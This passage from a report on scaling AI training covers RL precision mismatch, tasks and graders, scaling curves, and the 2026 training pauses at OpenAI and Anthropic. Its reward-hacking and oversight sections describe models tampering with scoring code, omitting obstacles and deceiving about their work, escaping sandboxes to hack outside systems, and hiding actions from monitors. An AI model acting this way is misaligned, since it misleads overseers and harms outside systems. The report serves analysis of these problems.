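- Others make the arithmetic more precise. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues, who found that switching both programs from BF16 to FP16 reduced the mismatch substantially. FP16 also has 16 bits, but its steps between 2 and 4 are 1/512 instead of 1/64. The price is a much narrower range, with 65,504 as the largest number.
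- For mixture-of-experts models, the software can record which experts the generator used and make the training program use the same ones. *Relax* reports that this cut the mismatch by about 38% in a 30-billion-parameter model.
- *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as something that changes during training and suppresses it with smaller updates. Its method halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a set minimum.

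The largest reported benefit came from a small change, which was to calculate the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs. The Chinese company MiniMax had introduced this method. When Khatri and colleagues used it, the final pass rate they projected for an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.52 to 0.61. But reducing the mismatch does not always improve learning. In the *Relax* experiment, rewards followed the same path with and without the 38% reduction, so the original mismatch evidently did not harm learning in that run.

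*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests why no single remedy has been enough. The part of the mismatch that comes from the programs' arithmetic stays roughly constant, while another part changes as the model trains. Outdated parameters add a further mismatch that better arithmetic can't remove. Using 8-bit numbers to speed up generation or letting the trainers run further ahead makes these problems worse, so developers may have to solve them again each time they make training faster.

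### Tasks and graders

RL also needs tasks of the right difficulty. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, none is above or below average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This almost never happens with a problem the model solves half the time, but it happens 19% of the time at a success rate of 90%, and 85% of the time at 99% or 1%.

A model uses up its training tasks as it improves, because it can no longer learn from problems that have become too easy. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped every problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. They could still train on one collection of 53,000 problems for several passes, because the model makes new attempts at the remaining problems on each pass and can learn from those.

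Tasks that are too hard waste much more running time as they get longer. Sixteen 8-hour attempts take 128 hours of running time, and if the model succeeds 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that every attempt fails and it learns nothing. A developer can't easily avoid this by choosing easier tasks, since the purpose of the training is to teach the model longer ones.

Unlike the stock of human text, the supply of tasks can grow if companies pay for it. Suppose an expert needs two working days to write and test one long task. Producing 53,000 tasks would then take about 480 person-years, which is expensive, but a company that spends billions on chips could afford it.

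Scoring the attempts may be harder. Khatri and colleagues used software that checks answers to math problems and tests that run the code for programming problems. No such program can check whether a legal memo is sound or a research report answers the client's real question. If a person needed half an hour to grade each attempt, 1,000 updates with 768 attempts each would take 384,000 hours, or more than 200 person-years. Another AI model can grade much faster, but the trained model learns to produce answers that the grader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

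### Reward hacking

A model that scores well without doing what its developers wanted is reward hacking. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* (2025), researchers asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong.

Models have also tampered with the scoring. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* (2025), the research institute METR found reward hacking in about 1% to 2% of its tests of o3. In a test of how fast a program ran, o3 replaced the computer's timing functions with its own code, which reported very short times. In another, it found the reference answers in the test program's memory and returned them as its own.

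Cheating that starts out rare can spread quickly during training. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts always get full marks, while its honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. If each round of training teaches the model to imitate its successful attempts, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts rises fivefold per round. After three rounds, the model cheats 56% of the time. If honest attempts succeed only 2% of the time, as they might on a very long task, the model cheats 96% of the time after two rounds. Real training changes the model more gradually, but the calculation shows why harder tasks make a faulty grader more dangerous.

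OpenAI has tried to get a model to report its own cheating. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores the report only for honesty, so a model that cheats is still rewarded for admitting it. In stress tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke a rule and hid it in 4.4% of cases. Its reports became more accurate even as it learned to fool a weak grader with its main answers. OpenAI presents the method as a way to detect cheating, which it does not prevent.

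The problem persists in OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the models' system card as saying that they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A grader that judges the work by the report would reward such omissions, although other parts of training could also cause them.

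Mowshowitz, who writes on Substack as thezvi, collected reviews of Astra in November 2026. He concluded that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. The software and media company Every tested Astra on its staff's real work, and nobody who tried it switched to it. Every's reviewers complained that it stopped too early when building complete programs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do to make the models pleasant to work with.

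Other users were enthusiastic, especially about mathematics. One reported that Astra finished a project he had spent two months on with a rival model. These are informal reactions selected by one blogger, and they cannot establish what went wrong in training. Still, they fit the expected result of RL, a model that is strongest where software can check the answer and weaker where success depends on understanding what someone meant.

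OpenAI had already cancelled the release of an intermediate model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, and that OpenAI finds it hard to balance the two. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) reports that the company plans to keep the same base model and use further RL to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI is therefore treating the failure as an engineering problem in post-training.

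### Predicting the gains from RL

Developers would waste less compute if they could predict the result of a large RL run from a small one, as they do in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this question. They first compared individual design choices on an 8-billion-parameter model, using about 4,000 GPU-hours for each. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then tested the recipe with each choice removed in turn, using runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

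Throughout, they measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

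For the standard ScaleRL recipe, C_mid is about 2,500 GPU-hours and B is 1.92. At ten times C_mid, the model reaches 98.8% of its total gain, so another tenfold increase in compute can add only about 1% of that gain. The table shows how the curve changed with other settings. Its last column is calculated from the fitted curves.

| Setting | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours for half the gain | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
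|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,300 | 36,000 |
| 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,900 | 40,000 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,200 | 16,000 |

Three identical runs gave ceilings that differed by up to about 0.02, so the effect of the larger model is clearer than the other two. Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, outperformed the smaller model while using a sixth as much RL compute. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover these results, also ranks model size as the most effective option tested.

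The forecasts were accurate, but they were easier to make than they may appear. For the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of the total gain it would ever make by the halfway point and 98% by the end. The pass rate could therefore have risen by no more than about 0.03 in the half they predicted. Predicting that the curve would flatten was still useful, because a power law (the kind of curve common in pretraining) fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. But an accurate forecast across a doubling of compute is little evidence of what will happen over the next factor of ten.

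The ceiling is specific to one recipe, one model and one set of problems. Before the change to 32-bit numbers in the last layer, a developer would have concluded that RL could not take the 8-billion-parameter model beyond a pass rate of 0.52, when rounding was causing the limit. Longer attempts and a larger model raised the ceiling again. The pass rate also can't exceed 1 on any fixed set of problems, so the curve has to flatten eventually, and harder problems would start a new curve.

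Other results suggest that the recipe for a given model begins to settle. When Khatri and colleagues removed single improvements from the finished recipe, the ceiling usually stayed within the margin of error. Even the change to 32-bit numbers made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. The remaining ways to raise the ceiling required more compute. According to the fitted curves, attempts of up to 32,000 tokens took 4.5 times as many GPU-hours to reach 90% of their gain.

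A larger model could also bring back problems that the smaller one no longer had. Scout still benefited from 32-bit numbers in the last layer. Training with GSPO, an alternative method, sometimes diverged on the 8-billion-parameter model, but restarting from a checkpoint fixed it. On Scout, training kept failing after repeated restarts, and the team found no bug that explained it. Scout differs in both design and size, so either could be responsible. In both cases, a choice that worked well enough on the small model did not carry over, which fits the view that every increase in scale brings new problems.

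### Toby Ord's case that RL scales poorly

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that RL gives a poor return on compute. He compared two charts OpenAI had published of o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in either RL compute or the compute the model used to think about a problem, but the gain from RL was only about half as large. By this estimate, a developer would need a hundred times as much RL compute to match the benefit of letting the model think ten times longer.

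Ord also argued that the early gains from RL seemed to require little extra compute because companies had started with so little RL. By DeepSeek's figure, RL for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, so if pretraining takes 100 units, RL takes 3.75. The first tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 103.75 to 137.5, or by about a third. The second raises it to 475, about 3.5 times as much, and the third to 3,850, about eight times as much again. Once RL accounts for most of the compute, as Sutskever said it now does, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by nearly ten.

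A pass-or-fail score also provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Longer tasks therefore reduce how much the model can learn from each hour of computation, unless developers also score intermediate steps.

Khatri and colleagues' curves are compatible with Ord's straight lines, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks nearly straight when compute is plotted in factors of ten. At the upper end, their result is less favourable to RL than his, since the gains from a fixed recipe almost disappear. But their results are also the best reply to his estimate, which comes from one company's charts for one model. Khatri and colleagues got the same performance from a sixth of the RL compute by starting with a larger model. A developer who improves the recipe or the base model can get more from the same compute than the old curve predicts.

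Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching models to use longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every run. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on its own test of long professional tasks, while using 22% fewer output tokens. This weakens Ord's claim but does not refute it, because OpenAI chose the test and does not separate the effect of RL from that of other changes.

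Amodei sees log-linear gains from RL as a sign that RL is following the same path as pretraining. Ord mostly agrees about the shape of the curve but concludes that companies will soon be unable to afford the next steps. They disagree mostly about how much each further gain is worth and how quickly better methods will make it cheaper. Neither o1's competition results nor Khatri and colleagues' experiments can settle that for 8-hour tasks, because both rely on short problems whose answers a program can check.

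## Securing and overseeing capable models while they train

A model learning to build software for eight hours at a time needs a computer, and often other tools and a network connection. If it gets beyond that computer, it can affect other people's systems while it is still in training. Developers therefore train such models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what a program can reach, and use other software to monitor the models.

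The sandbox strength a model requires depends more on the model's skill than on the size of the cluster. A model that only predicts text can train on 100,000 GPUs without interacting with anything outside the sandbox, but one that is good at finding software flaws may find one in its own sandbox, even when training on a few hundred GPUs. A developer can therefore need a stronger sandbox than it did for its previous model, even if it uses no more compute.

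### What stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability it classes as critical. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was holding back its largest planned RL run while it studied smaller ones. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

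In three incidents, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic then paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a task with its associated files, programs and scoring. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review.

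In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company paused training of its most capable models.

| When | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | One RL run, which went back to an earlier checkpoint | Three days of training discarded |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | All changes to RL environments in production | About a month |
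| By 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI | The largest planned RL run | At least ten days |
| By 31 August 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | Training of the most capable models | 11 days |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for the next model | At least six weeks |

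Before ending the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs. It then said its tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online undetected, which leaves open the possibility of a harder way.

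Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

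OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during the same pause, but for a different reason. The model was not one of those whose training had stopped. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model overstepped its limits and was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old at the time.

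### What has to be in place before a large run

OpenAI now wants its researchers to write a safety case before they start a large RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI companies should be able to make such an argument for developing a system as well as for deploying it.

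OpenAI described its approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. According to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. The executives in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every use of a model's output, because a badly behaved model could pass on its faults when it writes training data or grades other models.

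Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They refer suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the earlier example of an RL run with an update every 17.5 minutes, the model would change three times in that hour, so engineers need to be able to undo training as well as stop it.

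OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between types of work. In Khatri and colleagues' RL set-up, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated attempts. Monitoring those attempts at the 20% rate would take about 13 more GPUs, increasing the run's GPU count by 16%. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, that growth would cover the increase in less than six weeks. The overhead is modest as long as the rate stays near 20%, but would matter much more if better models needed disproportionately more monitoring.

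By November, OpenAI had also decided to train its frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies most heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because that is when it is least sure of a model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). A model needs to pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before release.

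Anthropic's new requirements focus on its RL environments. By spring 2026 the company was producing these faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to judge each one the software flagged. In February, its Mythos Preview model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, so engineers discarded three days of training and changed the environments. During the April freeze they rebuilt the whole system and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Every environment now has to meet a common specification, and each repaired one had to pass a new review before returning to training.

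Anthropic tested what might happen without such checks by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's released models. This is good evidence that flawed scoring can produce a security risk. However, the experiment deliberately concentrated flawed environments, so it doesn't show how many a normal training run could safely include.

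### Why monitoring gets harder

Monitors depend heavily on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out, and OpenAI calls this quality monitorability. Training can damage it if the scoring software rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, because the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and behave as before. Anthropic tries hard to avoid scoring the reasoning but found that some of its runs had done so because of errors in the training set-up.

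OpenAI's earlier study CoT-Control was reassuring because it found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since said he expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to recognise more often that they are in a test or in training. Anthropic also says that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance, and concedes that its checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as it later saw.

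These are the developers' own assessments, and they are hard to check by counting incidents, because the most important incidents are the ones nobody notices. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company's first incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began the search that uncovered it only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the software's correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

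Poor monitoring is harder to deal with than most hardware failures, such as a broken GPU, which stop the job. As with silent data corruption, training continues and the engineers have no reason to look for a fault.

### A common limit tied to loss

In an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that leading developers agree on a first limit, measured partly by loss. No company would go beyond it until developers reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

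He chose loss because OpenAI's models gained major abilities that nobody had clearly foreseen as their loss on the company's main test data fell from about 0.99 to below 0.8. He expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. By the time anyone first uses a model in that range, he wants developers to have agreed on how to test such models and how to challenge the safety cases for them.

A limit on loss would cover improvements that a limit on compute would miss, because better algorithms also lower the loss. Pachocki thinks this could soon matter. After seeing OpenAI's models solve one open mathematical problem after another, he believes AI could produce a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. A developer could also use a scaling law to estimate before a run whether the model would cross the loss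 limit.

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in the measure. Companies use different test data, and the same model can have very different losses on different text. For example, the average error of Roberts and colleagues' largest model was 0.27 bits per byte higher than its error on Wikipedia articles. With differences that large, a window 0.02 wide would work only if every company used the same test. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI measures its loss on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check the figures.

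Loss also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. Letting a model reason before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its base model's loss. OpenAI hoped to fix the problems of GPT-6.1 Astra by giving the same base model more RL, so a limit based on loss would treat the rejected and repaired versions the same. Pachocki therefore wants to combine loss with other measurements.

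OpenAI's leaders took up the idea eight days later. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, the first of which would concern whether they could reliably monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that even a well-aligned system could be hard to control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. They left open who would enforce the limits.

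### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He thought the idea made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, which left researchers without the plentiful material they have today. He believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

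He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation, which Diario TI summarises in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test the models, and regulators could block training as well as release. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. A company could train or deploy a model beyond a threshold only if its safety measures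 had improved to match.

His most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a markedly more capable model to help build the next generation, except in safety work. This would give people time to study each model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.

Amodei has some outside evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration came from AI. A waiting period would remove only part of AI's help, because the company could keep using its previous model.

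### Engineering problem or policy choice

This report began by defining an engineering problem as something that keeps a method from delivering its predicted gain. Anthropic's rollback in February fits that definition. The model was learning to please an imaginary reviewer rather than learning what its developers wanted, so they changed the environments to correct it. A company would have had a reason to stop the run even if it had no interest in safety.

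OpenAI's September pause is harder to classify. Repairing the sandboxes was an engineering task, but OpenAI made a policy choice to stop training until they were repaired, because it considered the risk unacceptable. A model that gets onto the internet may still learn well, and OpenAI did not claim that the run would have produced a weaker model.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is even closer to a pure policy decision. Amodei says no incident caused it. The company wanted to protect the new model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment, and nothing technical prevented it from starting in November. The idea of such pauses also predates the 2026 incidents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that already set conditions for halting development, and *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which evaluations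 for dangerous capabilities would trigger pauses.

The engineering part is likely to recur. OpenAI tests its sandboxes with its strongest models, and each new generation is better at attacking them, so a sandbox that contained the last generation may not contain the next. This supports the view that every advance brings new problems, although the advance here is in capability and need not involve ten times the compute.

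### How much time the delays cost

OpenAI's two main pauses lasted 25 days in total, around 6% of the roughly 56 weeks between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic's six weeks would be about 11% of the same period. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about 17% in six weeks, so a company that waits that long falls behind its own schedule by a small fraction of an order of magnitude.

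These figures are incomplete. OpenAI says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays", and some work stayed paused long after the two weeks ended. But smaller experiments continued at both companies, which made up for some of the lost time.

Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. OpenAI gives this competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. But six weeks is only about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk, and the delay does not slow the field if other companies carry on.

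Google evidently did, since Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who calls Amodei's essay the smartest version of a dangerous idea. Le Pogam objects that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down, and that rules for companies with large legal teams would let the established ones keep newcomers out. His objection is about who would hold the power to slow AI development, so it would stand even if the security problems were as serious as Amodei believes.

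A better argument for continuing is that developers discover many faults only by using their models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It might not have found those failures if employees had never used the model. But the case also shows that a company can learn from a model and still pause its use when something goes wrong.

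Others doubt that Anthropic has slowed down much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pretraining or can check the actual one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk to investors on 26 October, and it released models on 22 September and 9 November. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

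Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts if they saw the schedules and the safety work themselves. Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger precautions than Amodei does, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access of an employee.

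## What past attempts to scale up show

Few companies describe how a very large training run went. OpenAI is a partial exception, because members of its GPT-4.5 team discussed their run on video in April 2025, two months after the model's release. The team uses a whole version number to mean a hundredfold increase in scale, so they were aiming for GPT-4.5 to be one order of magnitude beyond GPT-4.

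### How OpenAI trained GPT-4.5

According to the notes and quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 project began about two years before the discussion they cover, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team prepared for about a year before training, doing several very large trial runs and checking whether each proposed improvement kept its benefit as models grew. Six to nine months before training started, the people designing the model and the computer system began to work out both together. One speaker recalled that the model took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

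The software used for GPT-4 would not have been enough to train GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explains that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several and change how the system managed the state of the run. His explanation appears in annotated excerpts from the discussion published by Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputing. The engineers could identify in advance what the old software lacked, without trying it at the new size. That makes GPT-4.5 better evidence for the link between size and new problems than a list of changes between two models would be.

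OpenAI started the run with known problems unsolved. Waiting for every fix would have left an expensive cluster idle, and the team thought it could fix many problems during the run. New hardware made the start harder, because a new generation of chips fails much more often in its first months than later, once engineers understand its faults. A schedule based on the later failure rate allows too little time for the start.

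The run was so slow at first that the team's status page showed an estimate of about two years to completion. As engineers fixed the worst problems, the estimate fell to an acceptable length. They also changed parts of the training method during the run, and some of these changes helped more than they had expected.

One fault in an OpenAI training run took a long time to find. The run crashed about once every hundred or every thousand steps, which was rare enough to ignore, and the engineers had several other symptoms that seemed unrelated. When they voted on the most likely cause, the correct one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple addition function in PyTorch, the open-source software used for most AI training. OpenAI used its own code for most calculations but relied on PyTorch for a few unimportant ones, and these used a part of PyTorch that hardly anybody else did. When an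 engineer fixed the bug, the other symptoms disappeared too.

Such a bug can survive a year of preparation because short tests are likely to miss it. A fault that appears once in 1,000 steps has only about a 10% chance of showing up in a test of 100 steps, but it would occur about 1,560 times in a run of 1.56 million updates, like the one in the earlier example. The bug was not specific to large models, and a small run would eventually have hit it too, but a crash or two is easier to ignore in a small run than repeated crashes are in a large one.

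The team also had trouble telling faults from harmless noise. One speaker estimated that when the curves looked really bad, they turned out to be fine about half the time. Joseph's point that outsiders cannot tell a mistake from a limit evidently applied to insiders too during the run.

### What the extra compute bought

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the new model with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. GPT-4.5 did not reason before answering.

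| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Paid freelance programming (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and scored four times as high in mathematics. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the kind of question. But o3-mini, a much smaller model, beat GPT-4.5 by a wide margin in mathematics and software repair.

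Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens to use GPT-4.5, which Lockwood calculates as 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. On the day of release, OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 did not replace GPT-4o and warned that it might stop offering the new model to developers.

*Making sense of OpenAI's models*, a 2025 article by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, notes that the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4.5 on most benchmarks. It also notes that when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 to free GPUs.

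The GPT-4.5 team said that people had liked the model far more than expected, and praised its common sense and feeling for nuance. Lockwood calls it "not very interesting" and "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". The benchmark results support neither description very well. A scaling law predicts loss, and the team said that GPT-4.5's loss had followed the prediction, although they gave no figures. Lockwood's objection is really to the price. For many uses, a tenfold increase in pretraining was worse value than RL on a smaller model, which is an argument for the claim that gains no longer justify their cost.

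That judgement can change when chips or methods improve. Users also had no version of GPT-4.5 that could reason, so the comparison with o3-mini is between a large model without RL and a small one with it. OpenAI expected pretraining and RL to complement each other, and in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger base model made RL much more effective.

### What the team expected to need next

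Tootoonchian said that another tenfold step would mainly require fault tolerance. With the existing software, his team could barely keep the GPT-4.5 training run going. He wanted the network to work around its own faults without involving the training program. He also wanted the training method and the hardware designed together, so that a failure would not create work for the operators. In 2026, Meta and Google described systems of roughly this kind, which use replicas at Meta and separately training groups at Google.

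The other constraint was data. Up to GPT-4, researchers had mostly been short of compute and worked on using it better. Starting with GPT-4.5, they were short of some kinds of data instead. The team thought the remedy would be many small gains in how much a model learns from each token, "10% here, 20% there". A training run with ten times the compute needs 3.16 times as many tokens, so if such gains multiply, between 6 and 12 of them would let the same text support that run.

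They did not think network speed, memory or computing power was the single bottleneck, because a team that designs the model and cluster together can shift the load from one to another. When asked about a run on ten million GPUs, they expected one to happen, but expected that its parts would not all stay synchronized.

### Runs that slipped

Reports of failed runs are harder to assess because companies seldom publish them and journalists usually rely on anonymous employees. The best-known case is Behemoth, the largest model in Meta's Llama 4 family. Meta confirmed in April 2025 that Behemoth was still training and would have nearly 2 trillion parameters. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to make the model much better than earlier ones.

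The job on about 32,000 GPUs that Salpekar and colleagues described also trained a model with 2 trillion parameters, and it lost little time to failures. If that model was Behemoth, which seems likely from its size, the cluster worked well and the problem was in the model. It is unclear from Meta's statements and the press reports whether the problem was a fault in the data or method that more work would have fixed.

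Another case is OpenAI's pretraining after GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, though much of the account is inference by outsiders. AI Futures Project reconstructed the family tree of OpenAI's models from each model's knowledge cutoff and the price of using it. If a reasoning model and a base model have different cutoffs, the reasoning model very probably wasn't built from that base, and similar prices suggest similar sizes. On this basis, AI Futures Project guessed that GPT-4.5 was about five times as large as GPT-4o. It also predicted that GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5, or a new base model of about the same size, with much more post-training.

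That prediction was probably wrong. Analysts who later tested what each model knew about recent events found a common pattern in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which suggests that all four came from one pretraining run. If so, OpenAI built its main products on the same base for about a year and a half and improved them mostly by post-training.

In December 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, had told colleagues that the company had solved key problems in its pretraining while developing a model code-named Garlic. Chen reportedly also said that Garlic improved on a much larger previous best model, which the article identified as GPT-4.5. This suggests that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining and found a fix. Some analysts also suspect that an earlier attempt failed completely, but they are working from code names and leaks.

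### OpenAI's published loss series

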